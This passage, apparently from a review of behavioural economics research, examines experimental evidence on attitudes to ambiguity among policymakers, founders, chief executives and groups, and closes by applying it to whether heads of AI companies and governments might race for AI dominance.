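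Only the choice between the known and the unknown urn compares students' and policymakers' attitudes to ambiguity. It suggests that students are a tolerable guide to the direction of policymakers' attitudes, but may overstate how common ambiguity aversion is among policymakers. The comparison does not cover long shots, losses or bets within the policymakers' own field.

The Paris study does not cover elected politicians either. Berger and Bosetti describe most of their participants as elite bureaucrats, and they knew of no earlier study of ambiguity attitudes in a comparable elite. Bureaucrats usually reach the negotiating table through a series of appointments. Candidates for office give up other work for an unknown chance of winning, so elected politicians may include a larger share of ambiguity seekers than the 15% found in Paris. They may also just be overconfident about winning, and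 a study of politicians would have to separate overconfidence from ambiguity seeking.

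## Founders and chief executives

Economists have offered founders, chief executives, managers and ordinary residents the same bets to compare their attitudes to ambiguity. Founders disliked unknown odds on chance events about as much as everyone else did, although people often assume that founders like ambiguity because they give up other work for an unknown chance of success. Founders differed from the other groups in how they responded to possible losses, to rivals and to strangers they had to trust.

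### How selection could change the group

In a 1979 theory by Kihlstrom and Laffont, the people who mind risk least become entrepreneurs and the rest take jobs. The same could hold for ambiguity. If ambiguity seekers, who make up 23% of the Dutch panel, were twice as likely as other people to found a company, they would make up 37% of founders. If they were also twice as likely to raise outside money, and twice as likely to keep expanding rather than sell, they would make up 70% of the founders who get through all three stages. Experiments on students or officials would then be poor evidence about how the people who run large new companies treat ambiguity.

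Confidence could have a similar effect, since people who overrate their chances are more likely to start a company. But selection can also favour caution. Holm, Opper and Nee (2013), in *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty*, suggest that markets may eliminate founders who take unnecessary risks. Boards may also not want to appoint chief executives who take such risks.

### Three reasons to enter an uncertain market

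According to Todesco's *For Love of Ambiguity Entrepreneurs Kiss Toads That Will Never Become Princes*, close to 75% of people who choose entrepreneurship would have been better off as wage workers. Almost 80% of angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, never recoup it.

Liking ambiguity is only one possible reason for entering. Suppose a venture loses €100,000 if it fails and earns €400,000 if it succeeds, and its true chance of success is 25%, so it earns €25,000 on average. Someone who feels a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain would still turn it down, because they need a chance of success of at least one in three. Any of the changes in the table would make this person enter.

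| Reason for entering | What changes in the example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the odds | The person thinks the chance is 40% | Their predictions come true less often than they expect |
| Liking ambiguity | They judge the chance correctly, but find the venture as good as a known 40% chance | They prefer the venture to a lottery with the same judged chance |
| Minding losses less | They feel a loss only 1.2 times as strongly as a gain, so a 23% chance is enough | They accept more bets with known odds that mix gains and losses |

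Founding a company does not show which of the three traits a founder has, and a founder may have all of them. Only one of the three is clearly a mistake. In this example, the person who minds losses less makes the choice that earns more on average.

### Chinese chief executives and other residents

Holm and colleagues drew 700 chief executives at random from firm registers in seven cities of China's Yangzi delta. Their companies were at least three years old and had 130 employees on average. Of the chief executives, 86% owned their company and 78% had founded or co-founded it. For comparison, the researchers drew 200 residents of the same region, similar in age and sex, from household registers.

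Interviewers visited the participants, gave each of them four tasks and paid them for one task, drawn at random. The average payment was ¥289 for 25 minutes, about half a day's income for the typical chief executive. The tasks separated uncertainty about chance from uncertainty about other people:

- For ambiguity, participants chose between a sure sum and a bet that paid ¥580 or ¥15 with unknown chances. In one version they knew that each outcome had a chance of at least 25%.
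- For competition, they took a trivia quiz for either a fixed fee per correct answer or a place in a contest. The contest paid ¥50 per correct answer to the best player and ¥5 to anyone else.
- For trust, they could let a stranger decide whether they received ¥580 or ¥15, or take a lottery over the same two sums with known odds. Choosing the ¥580 cost the stranger ¥5.

The remaining tasks measured attitudes to known odds. The table shows the values implied by the average points at which participants switched from one option to the other.

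| What participants valued | Chief executives | Other residents |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous bet, chances unknown | ¥218 | ¥222 |
| Ambiguous bet, each outcome at least 25% likely | ¥218 | ¥217 |
| Contest against one rival, per correct answer | ¥26 | ¥26 |
| Contest against three rivals, per correct answer | ¥27 | ¥24 |
| A stranger's decision, as a known chance of ¥580 | 36% | 33% |

Chief executives valued the ambiguous bets almost the same as other residents did. For the bet with completely unknown chances, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ¥18 less to ¥9 more, so any special liking for ambiguity is small. The result is less certain after controlling for income, education and family background, because the typical chief executive earned eight times as much as the typical resident. With those controls, the interval includes differences of about half a standard deviation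 in either direction.

The task is also an imperfect measure of attitudes to ambiguity, because participants compared the ambiguous bet with a sure sum rather than with a bet with known odds. Their answers therefore also depended on their dislike of risk and their guesses about the chances. Before controls, the chief executives were more cautious than other residents when they chose between a sure sum and a bet with known odds, but not when the odds were unknown. This could mean that they minded ambiguity slightly less. But the difference in caution disappeared when Holm and colleagues added the controls, which leaves little for a difference in attitudes to ambiguity to explain.

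The chief executives were more willing to compete than the comparison group, but only when they faced three rivals. The difference was statistically weak without controls (p = 0.08) and became clear with them. Both groups expected 48% to 49% of other participants to beat them, so overconfidence does not explain the difference. Holm and colleagues conclude that chief executives like competition for its own sake.

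The participants' beliefs suggest that both groups greatly overvalued a contest against three rivals. Someone who expects 48% of other people to score higher has about a 14% chance of beating three of them, which makes the contest worth about ¥11 per answer. The chief executives valued it at ¥27 and the other residents at ¥24. Against one rival, the same reasoning makes the contest worth about ¥30, and both groups valued it at about ¥26. The participants almost ignored the number of rivals, as people insensitive to likelihood would. This calculation is rough because it uses average beliefs and leaves out that winners usually have more correct answers, but the error common to both groups looks much larger than the difference between them.

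The trust task measures a matching probability, the known chance that a person considers as good as relying on a stranger's decision. It was 36% for chief executives and 33% for other residents (p = 0.01). Chief executives may have expected more kindness from strangers, as Holm and colleagues believe, or they may have minded ambiguity less when it came from a person, and the task can't distinguish between these explanations.

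Holm and colleagues think it more likely that people already inclined to trust and compete become chief executives than that running a company teaches them to. Chief executives with more than 15 years in business behaved much like those with less than five. But people could also change soon after founding a company, which the study could not detect because its sample contains no company in its first three years.

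### Dutch entrepreneurs, managers and employees

Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship*, used the economists' measures of attitudes to risk, loss and ambiguity on the same people. In late 2013, 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands answered an online questionnaire. The managers are a closer match for the entrepreneurs than the general public is, because they were similar to the entrepreneurs in age, education and income.

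In the ambiguity task, participants chose between drawing from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, where red paid €300, and an urn with an unknown mix, where red paid between €250 and €475. In the loss task, they could accept or refuse a gamble with an even chance of winning €6 or losing between €1 and €10. In the risk task, they chose between an even chance of €300 and various sure sums. The table gives the average number of cautious choices out of ten in each task, along with participants' ratings of themselves. Higher numbers mean more aversion.

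| Measure | Entrepreneurs | Managers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated aversion to risk, 0 to 10 | 3.10 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| Risk with known odds | 5.03 | 5.17 | 5.78 |
| Possible losses | 4.77 | 5.08 | 5.29 |
| Ambiguity | 5.88 | 5.90 | 5.54 |

If anything, entrepreneurs were slightly more averse to ambiguity than employees: they wanted a prize about €8 larger before they accepted the unknown urn. This gap disappeared when Koudstaal and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education, experience and income. The 95% interval for the controlled difference runs from about −0.12 to 0.16 standard deviations, much narrower than in the Chinese study.

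About 30% of all participants refused the unknown urn even when it paid €475 instead of €300. Some may have suspected a trick, because they could bet only on red. Such suspicion probably raised measured aversion in every group. It would hide a liking for ambiguity among entrepreneurs only if they were more suspicious than the others. The chance of being paid was also low, at about one in 62 for entrepreneurs and managers and one in 196 for employees.

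Apart from their opinion of themselves, entrepreneurs differed from managers only in how they responded to possible losses. Losing €10 hardly matters to a manager, so Koudstaal and colleagues ran a second experiment in December 2014 with 697 entrepreneurs, 265 managers and 969 employees. Participants considered bets with an even chance of winning €300 or losing up to €350, with any loss taken from their earnings in the study. Entrepreneurs again accepted more of these bets than managers did. The two groups did not differ on bets that offered only gains or only losses, so the difference was in how they weighed a loss against a gain.

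The researchers also checked this without a gamble. They asked half of the participants how much they would pay for a bread tray, and the other half how little they would accept for one they had been given as part of their prize. People who dislike losses ask more to part with something than they would pay to get it. The average selling price was 1.65 times the buying price for entrepreneurs, 1.86 times for managers and 2.00 times for employees.

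The difference in loss aversion is consistent but modest. Koudstaal and colleagues estimate that the median entrepreneur feels a loss 1.71 times as strongly as a gain, compared with 1.87 times for the median manager. In the example of the €100,000 venture, this lowers the chance of success a person needs from 32% to 30%. That could tip a close decision, but it would not lead many people into ventures with poor odds.

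The study does not show why entrepreneurs and employees responded differently to losses. Entrepreneurs in young and older companies differed from employees by about the same amount, which points towards selection, as in China. But 71% of the entrepreneurs had once been managers. Koudstaal and colleagues note that companies may make managers more averse to losses by blaming them for failures more than they credit them for successes. If so, leaving the job could reduce that aversion.

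### Chief executives and rare large losses

A smaller experiment tested how chief executives respond to rare losses, but it provides evidence only about risk, because participants knew all the odds. List and Mason (2009), in *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?*, gave 29 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills and 101 students 40 choices between pairs of lotteries. Chief executives could lose $80, $30 or nothing, and students could lose a tenth as much. The chance of the largest loss ranged from 1% to 20%. Participants had earned the money at stake earlier in the session.

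Chief executives and students both often broke the rules of expected utility. Chief executives accepted slightly more risk than students when the largest loss was unlikely, but became more cautious as the extreme outcomes grew more likely.

List and Mason also estimated what people would pay to make the worst loss less likely. Replacing half of a 10% chance of losing $80 with a 5% chance of losing $30 saves $2.50 on average, and people would pay about $1.70 for it. Doing the same with a 5% chance of losing $80 saves $1.25, and people would pay about $1.35. List and Mason conclude that calculations of expected costs understate what people would pay to avoid rare large losses, but only the second example supports this. The estimates for students and chief executives agree to a hundredth of a cent, which is suspiciously close for two separately estimated models, so the match adds little evidence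 that the groups are alike.

### Markets that depend on skill

The Chinese and Dutch ambiguity tasks used pure chance, but success in business depends partly on skill. In *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry*, Gutierrez, Åstebro and Obloj (2020) ran an experiment with 227 people in which they manipulated participants' confidence and let them decide whether to enter markets where success depended on either skill or chance.

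Overconfidence increased entry only where success depended on skill. Participants also preferred ambiguity in those markets, regardless of their confidence, which made them more willing to enter than when they knew their exact chances. According to Todesco, this preference accounts for 36% of the gap in entry between markets where success depended on skill and those where it did not. Gutierrez calls that comparable to the 35% lower earnings of the typical entrepreneur over ten years, but the two figures measure different things, so their similarity is not meaningful.

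Gutierrez and colleagues argue that earlier researchers were too quick to blame overconfidence for higher entry into skill-based markets. Their own conclusion depends on measuring beliefs accurately, because people who understate their chances will appear to like ambiguity. But it is consistent with the competence effect, which Heath and Tversky found with quizzes and predictions.

The experiment compares kinds of market, whereas Holm and colleagues and Koudstaal and colleagues compare kinds of people, and the results are compatible. Most people may like ambiguity when they bet on their own skill and dislike it when they bet on an urn. If so, founders would not need an unusual attitude to ambiguity, only a market in which they feel skilled. An employee who feels equally skilled might stay out of that market for lack of money, or because they mind losses more than founders do.

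### Whether founders love ambiguity

Holm and colleagues list three earlier comparisons of attitudes to ambiguity, and the entrepreneurial group was more tolerant in all three, which gives the popular claim some support. Schere (1982) surveyed 52 American founders and 65 managers. Koh (1996) surveyed 54 MBA students in Hong Kong, 22 of them inclined towards entrepreneurship. Macko and Tyszka (2009) ran an experiment with 40 Polish entrepreneurs and 86 students. None of the three studies drew participants at random, and their samples were far smaller than the Chinese and Dutch ones.

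Founders' descriptions of themselves may also have helped sustain the belief that they enjoy not knowing the odds. In the Dutch study, people's ratings of their own appetite for risk were related to their choices about risk, losses and ambiguity. Entrepreneurs who mind losses less may therefore call themselves risk takers, and listeners may take this to mean that they like ambiguity.

The two large studies contradict the claim for bets on chance at moderate odds. A typical new venture, however, has a small chance of a large gain and a large chance of a loss. Kocher and colleagues found that ordinary people often seek ambiguity in that situation. Neither large study offered founders such a bet, since founders could not lose money on the ambiguous bets in China and the Netherlands, and the Dutch bets with losses had known odds. Founders might like ambiguous long shots more than other people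 do, or just as much.

The most successful founders could also have unusual attitudes that the averages don't show. Dutch entrepreneurs with above-median incomes were slightly less averse to ambiguity than employees, by 0.12 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. An above-median income also doesn't identify the most successful founders. Of the 910 entrepreneurs, 43% had at most one employee, and only nine (about 1%) had more than 500. Even if those nine loved ambiguity, the average would barely change.

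## The influence of colleagues, critics and opponents

The founders and chief executives in the Chinese and Dutch studies chose between bets on their own, and nobody they worked with saw the result. At work they have to defend their decisions to a board or to investors, discuss them with colleagues, and allow for rivals whose plans they do not know. Experiments suggest that people avoid unknown odds more when others will judge the choice, and that discussion tends to bring them closer to neutrality towards ambiguity. The effect of an opponent depends on whether doubt about their next move is a reason to act or to hold back.

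### Choices that others will judge

Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, ran five experiments to test six explanations of why people avoid unknown odds. They found support for only one, that people expect others to evaluate the decision and so choose whatever is easiest to justify. People avoided the unknown odds more when more people were watching. PCI RR's *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance* (2022), a peer review of a plan to repeat the study, lists the main alternatives. People might suspect that the unknown option is biased against them, expect to blame themselves later, dislike uncertainty of any kind, or take the known odds only to break a tie.

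*Causes of ambiguity aversion* (Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker, 2008) explains why known odds are easier to defend. Someone who loses a bet at known odds had all the information there was and was unlucky, whereas critics can call a losing bet at unknown odds uninformed because the bettor lacked information that might have existed. Heath and Tversky used the same idea of credit and blame to explain why people like to bet on subjects they know. The fear of criticism seems realistic, because Kocher and Trautmann (2007) found that people correctly anticipate how unfavourably others view ambiguous options.

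A later replication, Yiu's (2022) master's thesis *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, supported evaluation by others as a reason for avoiding ambiguity, but also supported anticipated regret and suspicion of a biased urn. It used 804 American participants from an online marketplace. Regret and evaluation by others had almost equal effects, at about 1.4 standard deviations each. Effects that large are surprising because participants avoided ambiguity only weakly in the same study, so the effects may reflect how people explain a choice more than what drives it.

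### A prize that nobody else can judge

Experiments that add an audience show that judgment by others raises ambiguity aversion, but not how much aversion would remain without that judgment. In a bet for money, the experimenter knows which outcome the player wants and so knows who has lost. Trautmann and colleagues prevented this by using prizes that people rank differently. Each of 140 Dutch students was certain to win one of two films on DVD, *About a Boy* or *Catch Me If You Can*. In an earlier survey, most students had strongly preferred one of the two, and it was hard to guess which film a given student would choose.

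A throw of a die decided which film the student received. In the known version, each film won on three of the six numbers. In the unknown version, the student drew a card that divided the six numbers between the films in a proportion the student did not know. Half of the students told the experimenter in advance which film they wanted, and the other half kept it to themselves. For some students in each half, the unknown version cost 50 cents less. The table gives the share who chose the known version.

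| | Experimenter knew the preferred film | Preference stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions cost the same | 65% of 40 | 33% of 40 |
| Unknown version cost 50 cents less | 43% of 30 | 17% of 30 |

When the experimenter knew which film they preferred, students were about as averse to ambiguity as people in other Ellsberg experiments. When they kept their preference private, most chose the unknown odds, perhaps out of curiosity. Some students paid 50 cents more for the known odds, a large premium given that the preferred film was worth only about €2.20 more to them than the other one. Far more students paid it when the experimenter knew their preference.

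Trautmann and colleagues conclude that fear of a bad evaluation may be necessary for ambiguity aversion to arise at all. An experiment with 140 students and two films is too little evidence for that. The 95% confidence interval for the drop from 65% to 33% runs from about 12 to 53 percentage points, so the effect of privacy could be modest or very large. Dutch entrepreneurs, managers and employees also refused the unknown urn in an online questionnaire, with nobody in the room. A promise of anonymity is therefore not enough to make people neutral. This does not refute Trautmann and colleagues' conclusion, since the respondents were betting for money and may have imagined what the researchers would think of them.

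One piece of supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Trautmann and colleagues afterwards asked the students with private preferences which film they had wanted. Among those who had chosen the unknown odds and cared which film they got, 26 of 40 claimed to have won the one they wanted, more than the half expected by chance. The researchers infer that losing at unknown odds is more embarrassing, because they found no such excess among students who had chosen the known odds. But there were only 14 of those students, and eight claimed to have won, so the two shares (65% and 57%) are not meaningfully different.

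Two smaller experiments used ordinary Ellsberg bets. In one, 41 students chose between an even chance of €15 and an unknown chance of €16, with no real money involved. The researchers asked 19 of them to write down their name and email address, because someone from the economics department might contact them to ask for an explanation. Of those 19, 79% chose the known odds, compared with 50% of the students who stayed anonymous. In the other experiment, 63 people bet in front of a small group, and the experimenter read their choices aloud. Almost three-quarters chose the known urn. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about fear of disapproval would have paid €2.91 more for the known urn than for the unknown one, compared with €1.28 more among those who scored low.

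Investors, too, may be more willing to accept ambiguity when they don't have to justify their choices to someone else. Trautmann and colleagues note that people who trade online hold more growth and technology shares, which finance researchers often treat as more ambiguous, than people who use a traditional broker. Bolder investors may simply be more likely to go online, but in a 2005 study by Konana and Balasubramanian, many investors had both kinds of account and held more speculative shares in the online one. One investor they interviewed said of online trading, "I don't have to explain why I want to buy the stock."

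### Deciding on someone else's behalf

Directors and ministers take risks mainly with other people's money or safety, which gives critics more reason to blame them. Ritov and Baron reported in 1990 that parents were less willing to vaccinate their children when they did not know what kind of child suffered side effects. Fear of blame or regret could explain this. Parents may also think it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow it by doing nothing, which would make them reluctant even when the odds are known. The finding does not show that the parents would have taken the vaccine more readily themselves.

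Group votes are another way to test whether responsibility for others increases ambiguity aversion, because each vote can affect what the other members earn. Brunette, Cabantous and Couture (2014), in *Are individuals more risk and ambiguity averse in a group environment or alone?*, compared people's choices alone and in a group. In the group, people tended to be less averse to risk but more averse to ambiguity. Members were less risk averse under a unanimity rule than under majority voting, but the voting rule made no significant difference to their ambiguity aversion. The evidence for an effect of responsibility is therefore suggestive, and much more limited than the evidence on being watched.

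### Talking the choice over

Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian (2007) suggest in *An examination of ambiguity aversion* that discussion might reduce ambiguity aversion. Two people discussing an unknown urn may notice that they can bet on either colour, so their chance of winning is at least one half if they choose well. This is close to Raiffa's coin-toss argument. The pair can also share the blame if they lose. But when Keller and colleagues asked individuals and pairs how much they would pay for ambiguous bets, they found no conclusive difference.

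Charness and colleagues used real-money bets to test the effect of discussion. In the part of the study on persuasion, 272 students in California bet $10 on the colour of a slip of paper drawn from an envelope. Each envelope held 36 slips, of which between 9 and 14 were red, and the rest were green or blue in unknown proportion. With 12 red slips, red is on average as good a bet as green or blue. A student who bet on red when there were fewer than 12 red slips was averse to ambiguity, and one who avoided red when there were 13 sought it.

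The researchers then paired the students, where possible with one neutral partner in each pair, and let them talk before each chose again. In some sessions, both partners earned an extra $1.25 if they won and had made identical choices for all six envelopes. Charness and colleagues calculated that this was too little to make anyone give up a real preference, although a student with a weak preference might have agreed with a partner for the money. The bonus raised the share of pairs who agreed from 31% to 84%.

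*Ambiguity attitudes*, the 2012 working paper on the experiment, reports in a table how many students changed their attitude in each direction. The counts combine the sessions with and without the bonus.

| Attitude of the neutral student's partner | Partners who became neutral | Neutral students who took on the partner's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity seeking | 22 | 9 |
| No consistent attitude | 28 | 18 |
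| Ambiguity averse | 9 | 10 |

Students who were neutral towards ambiguity won over partners who liked it, but not those who disliked it. The share of all students who sought ambiguity fell from 12% before the discussion to 5% after a discussion with a bonus, while the share averse to it rose slightly, from 8% to 11%. A founder who likes unknown odds may therefore be easier to persuade than a colleague who dislikes them. The published paper, however, reports that neutral students also won over averse ones, to a lesser extent.

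The contrast between talk with and without the bonus seems less sharp in the counts than in the published paper, which also concludes that talk without the bonus had no effect. Without the bonus, 11 seekers became neutral and five neutral students became seekers. With it, the numbers were 11 and four. Both differences are in the same direction, and neither is significant in a two-sided test. The bonus clearly changed how often partners agreed. Students without a bonus did not have to discuss anything, and some may hardly have tried.

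### Why groups move towards neutrality

Keck, Diecidue and Budescu (2014), in *Group decisions under ambiguity*, found a clearer effect. Participants made decisions alone, alone after discussion with two others, and as a group of three. Individuals were more often neutral to ambiguity after the discussion than before it, and groups were more often neutral than individuals. Both ambiguity aversion and ambiguity seeking became less common.

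Part of the group effect could arise without anyone changing their mind. When three people vote on whether a bet is worth a given price, the result follows the middle of their three valuations, so the highest and lowest have no effect. If half of all people are neutral, a quarter averse and a quarter seeking, the middle member of a random group of three is neutral 69% of the time. But voting cannot explain why people who decided alone after a discussion also became more neutral. Keck and colleagues think persuasive communication within the groups may be responsible.

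Voting without discussion favours ambiguity neutrality only when neutral people fall between similar numbers of averse and seeking people. If 57% of members are averse, as in the average Ellsberg experiment, a random group of three has an averse majority 60% of the time. Voting alone therefore makes the attitude most members already hold more common in group decisions than among individuals.

*Collective choices under ambiguity* (2017) fairly describes the existing results on groups as mixed. But the experiments differed in whether people talked, voted or earned money for agreeing, so their results need not contradict one another.

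### Boards and cabinets

The result most likely to hold outside the laboratory is that people prefer an option they can defend. If anything, the pressure to do so should be greater in a boardroom, because a director or minister can lose a career over a failed decision, whereas the students in the experiments risked only brief embarrassment. But this pressure leads people to choose known odds only when known odds are easier to defend. Trautmann and colleagues describe people as choosing the most justifiable option when they do not know what their audience thinks and have not yet committed themselves. A chief executive whose investors have asked for bold bets knows what the audience thinks, and may find the cautious option harder to defend.

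The effect of discussion is less certain to carry over. The students in these groups were equals with little to lose by disagreeing, while cabinet members usually owe their posts to the person leading the discussion. An argument for neutrality that persuades a fellow student may therefore never be raised with a prime minister. Charness and colleagues also placed a neutral student in as many pairs as they could, but nobody does this for a board. If a founder picks directors who share the founder's liking for long shots, the board has no neutral member to argue against it.

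The experimental tasks were also easier to settle by argument than strategic decisions are. With an urn, an ambiguity-neutral person can show a colleague that giving up winning slips in exchange for known odds makes little sense. Directors who disagree about a new market usually disagree about the odds, and a group that agrees on one confident estimate after discussion may be no closer to the truth. None of these experiments measured whether discussion improved people's beliefs.

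### Why an opponent's choice is ambiguous

Rivals observe a decision maker's choices and also create ambiguity about their outcomes. Standard game theory, which studies decisions that depend on what others decide, usually assumes that players correctly anticipate one another's strategies. In practice, a company considering a price cut does not know how likely its competitor is to match it. Past behaviour is a poor guide, because the competitor may have learned from it and is also trying to guess what the company will do.

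Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) point out that other players, unlike nature, act consciously and have interests that match or conflict with one's own. They argue that people treat the acts of other humans as a special kind of uncertainty, even when there is no contest between them. They call this uncertainty social ambiguity. An investor who lends to a stranger, for example, faces social ambiguity but has no opponent. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker found no aversion to social ambiguity when other participants filled an urn.

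Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, measured how much ambiguity people see in another person's choice. Participants divide lottery tickets between an event and its opposite. Putting every ticket on the event gives a chance q of a prize if it happens, and putting every ticket on the opposite gives a chance 1 − q if it does not. The right split gives a chance q(1 − q) whether or not the event happens.

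Suppose q is 0.7. Someone who is sure that the event has a 30% chance finds all three options equally good, because each wins 21% of the time. Someone who thinks the chance could be anything from 20% to 40%, and judges each option by its worst case, values the event at 14%, the opposite at 18% and the mixture at 21%, and so divides the tickets. A person with one definite probability has a reason to divide them at no more than one value of q. The wider the range of q over which people divide their tickets, the more ambiguity they perceive.

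In a small pilot, one event was another participant's choice in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Participants saw almost as much ambiguity in that choice as in an Ellsberg urn, a container whose contents they could not see. People thus seem to be unsure of the odds when predicting a rival's decision, even when the rival has only two options.

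### Whether doubt about others makes people cautious

Attitudes to ambiguity measured in games differ from those measured in urn experiments, where averse people usually far outnumber seekers. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ivanov used games in 2011 to classify people's attitudes and found 32% ambiguity seeking, 46% neutral and 22% averse. Some of the seekers may only have been too optimistic about their opponents. Still, these results don't support the idea that people are generally cautious when they are unsure what another player will do.

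The effect of ambiguity about other players also depends on the game. Suppose two companies can each clean up a polluted river alone. If one fears that the other will do nothing, it has more reason to act. But if the river stays polluted unless both contribute, the same fear gives it a reason to save its money. Economists call the first case strategic substitutes and the second strategic complements, and Eichberger and Kelsey predicted in 2002 that ambiguity would have opposite effects in the two.

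In laboratory coordination games, where players do well only if their choices fit together, Kelsey and le Roux (2015) found that players tended to avoid ambiguous strategies. In their 2018 experiment, ambiguity about other players had opposite effects in games of strategic substitutes and games of strategic complements, as the theory predicts, and it had a larger effect than ambiguity in decisions that people made alone. Measuring a negotiator's attitude to ambiguity with an urn may therefore understate how strongly the negotiator reacts to doubt about the other side, and it does not show whether that doubt will lead the negotiator to do more or less.

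### A shared threshold in Spain

Brañas-Garza and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,500 people representative of the Spanish population by region, age, sex and education. They tested a different kind of ambiguity, about a problem that a group has to solve together. In groups of five, each person had €5 in a safe that a thief might empty, and could privately put some of it into a common pot for better protection. If the pot reached a threshold, the group would probably keep the rest of its money, and otherwise it would probably lose everything. The researchers had climate change in mind, since nobody knows exactly how much effort it takes to avoid a disaster.

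Some participants knew that the threshold was equally likely to be €5 or €10, while others knew only that it was one of the two. Some knew that the group had a 90% chance of stopping the thief if it reached the threshold and a 10% chance if it did not. Others knew only that the first chance was at least 80% and the second at most 20%. The table shows the chance of keeping the remaining money, assuming that people who face ambiguity expect the worst.

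| Total in the pot | All odds known | Threshold odds unknown | Theft odds unknown | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than €5 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| €5 to €9 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| €10 or more | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

When everything is unknown, anything less than €10 is useless to such a pessimist, so the theory predicted the highest contributions in that version. But ambiguity made no detectable difference. Participants gave about €2.75 when they knew all the odds, and the averages in the other three versions were within 11 cents of that. The estimates rule out an increase of more than about 22 cents in any version.

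The null result is convincing for this game, but the game left little room for ambiguity to raise contributions. With average gifts of €2.72, a typical group collected more than €13, well above the highest possible threshold. Someone who already expects the group to reach €10 has no reason to give more when the threshold is unclear. The instructions also never pointed out that any odds were unknown, and a reader could easily treat "at least eight times out of ten" much like "nine times out of ten". Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that policymakers need not worry much about ambiguity in problems such as climate change. The evidence supports this for citizens who give small sums and are willing to do more than the minimum, but less so for groups that struggle to reach the threshold. A 2011 experiment by Dannenberg and others found that groups coordinated less successfully when the threshold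 was uncertain.

The data also do not fit the possibility that the average hides opposite reactions, with optimists contributing less under ambiguity and pessimists more. The theory predicted that participants with more ambiguity aversion would give more, but they gave less on average, and the gap was largest when both the threshold and the theft odds were unknown. Ambiguity aversion was measured by how much more participants wanted for a bet with known odds than for one with unknown odds.

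Participants' expectations of the others mattered far more. For every extra euro they expected the other four members to give in total, they gave about 17 cents more. Adding these expectations to the analysis raised the explained share of the variation in contributions from 7% to 39%. Participants' own plans may partly have shaped their expectations, since people who plan to give little may assume that everyone else will do the same. The others' contributions were also uncertain in all four versions, so comparing the versions does not measure the effect of ambiguity about other people.

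Unlike the Spanish participants, who could not talk to one another or see what the others gave, delegates at a climate conference can ask for pledges, watch whether other countries keep them, and make their own contributions conditional. They also answer to governments that may punish them for giving too much. If expectations about others matter as much to delegates as they did to the Spanish participants, a credible pledge from another country may raise contributions more than a more precise estimate of the threshold would.

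## What the evidence implies for AI leaders facing a small chance of dominance

A few people could decide how fast the most capable AI systems advance. They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the leaders of the United States and China. Some of them may see a small chance of dominance, meaning lasting strategic or economic control for whoever first builds very advanced AI. Since nobody knows how large that chance is, their attitude to ambiguity could affect whether they race for dominance.

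No published study seems to have measured how the head of an AI company or a government responds to ambiguity about an unlikely gain. The negotiators, chief executives and founders in the earlier experiments had far less power, and none of these groups bet on a gain they knew to be unlikely. Any prediction about AI leaders therefore extends results from other people, mostly students, to much larger stakes.

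### Three chances that nobody knows

A leader who is deciding whether to race faces at least three unknown chances:

- the chance of winning dominance, which is an unlikely gain for most contenders;
- the chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, which a leader may regard as an unlikely loss;
- the chance that a rival wins, which depends on what both sides do.

Likelihood insensitivity makes a small chance of dominance more tempting and the risk of catastrophe more frightening. The closest experimental match to the whole decision is the bet with a 10% chance to win. Most people preferred the unknown odds in that bet, but only €10 was at stake.

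| What affects the attitude | Predicted effect on a leader with a small chance of winning | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small chance of a gain | Racing looks better | Good for chances near 10% when people compare known and unknown odds directly, but the 30-country experiment found almost no such effect and nobody has tested much smaller chances |
| Small chance of a loss | Racing looks worse if it could cause a catastrophe | Consistent among insurers, who also have business reasons, but mixed in the laboratory |
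| Feeling competent | Racing looks better | Good among students and in experimental markets that reward skill, untested on AI executives |
| Statistical training | Racing looks somewhat worse, because insensitivity falls | Weak, since most studies compare different people |
| Selection as a founder | Little change, except that losses matter slightly less | Good for ordinary founders, absent for the most successful |
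| Critics who will judge the choice | The leader takes the option that is easier to defend | Good that an audience makes students prefer known odds, but nobody has tested an audience that wants bold bets |
| Discussion with colleagues | The leader moves towards neutrality | Mixed, and only among equals |
| Doubt about rivals | Depends on whether one side's restraint is useless without the other's | Moderate, from laboratory games |

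The drivers do not add up to one prediction, because nobody has measured them together in the same people.

### An illustrative choice between racing and settling

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real leader. The head of an AI company can race for dominance or settle for a guaranteed share of the benefits. She values dominance at 1, losing the race at 0 and the share at 0.15, so she finds the share exactly as good as a known 15% chance of dominance. She believes that racing would give her a 5% chance of it.

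If she is neutral towards ambiguity, she settles, because 5% is less than 15%. If she instead has Anna's attitude, with an insensitivity (a) of 0.4 and an aversion (b) of 0.08, her 5% counts as 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 19%, and she races. She correctly judges her chance to be 5%, but still prefers it to a known 15%.

Her choice depends heavily on the two indices. The table applies the straight-line formula to other attitudes, including two averages from earlier experiments.

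| Attitude | a | b | What a judged 5% counts as | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 5% | Settle |
| Anna's | 0.40 | 0.08 | 19% | Race |
| Anna's, with half the insensitivity | 0.20 | 0.08 | 10% | Settle |
| Anna's, with more aversion | 0.40 | 0.20 | 13% | Settle |
| Anna's, with a liking for her own field | 0.40 | −0.08 | 27% | Race |
| Dutch panel average | 0.58 | 0.07 | 28% | Race |
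| Students in 30 countries | 0.17 | 0.17 | 4% | Settle |

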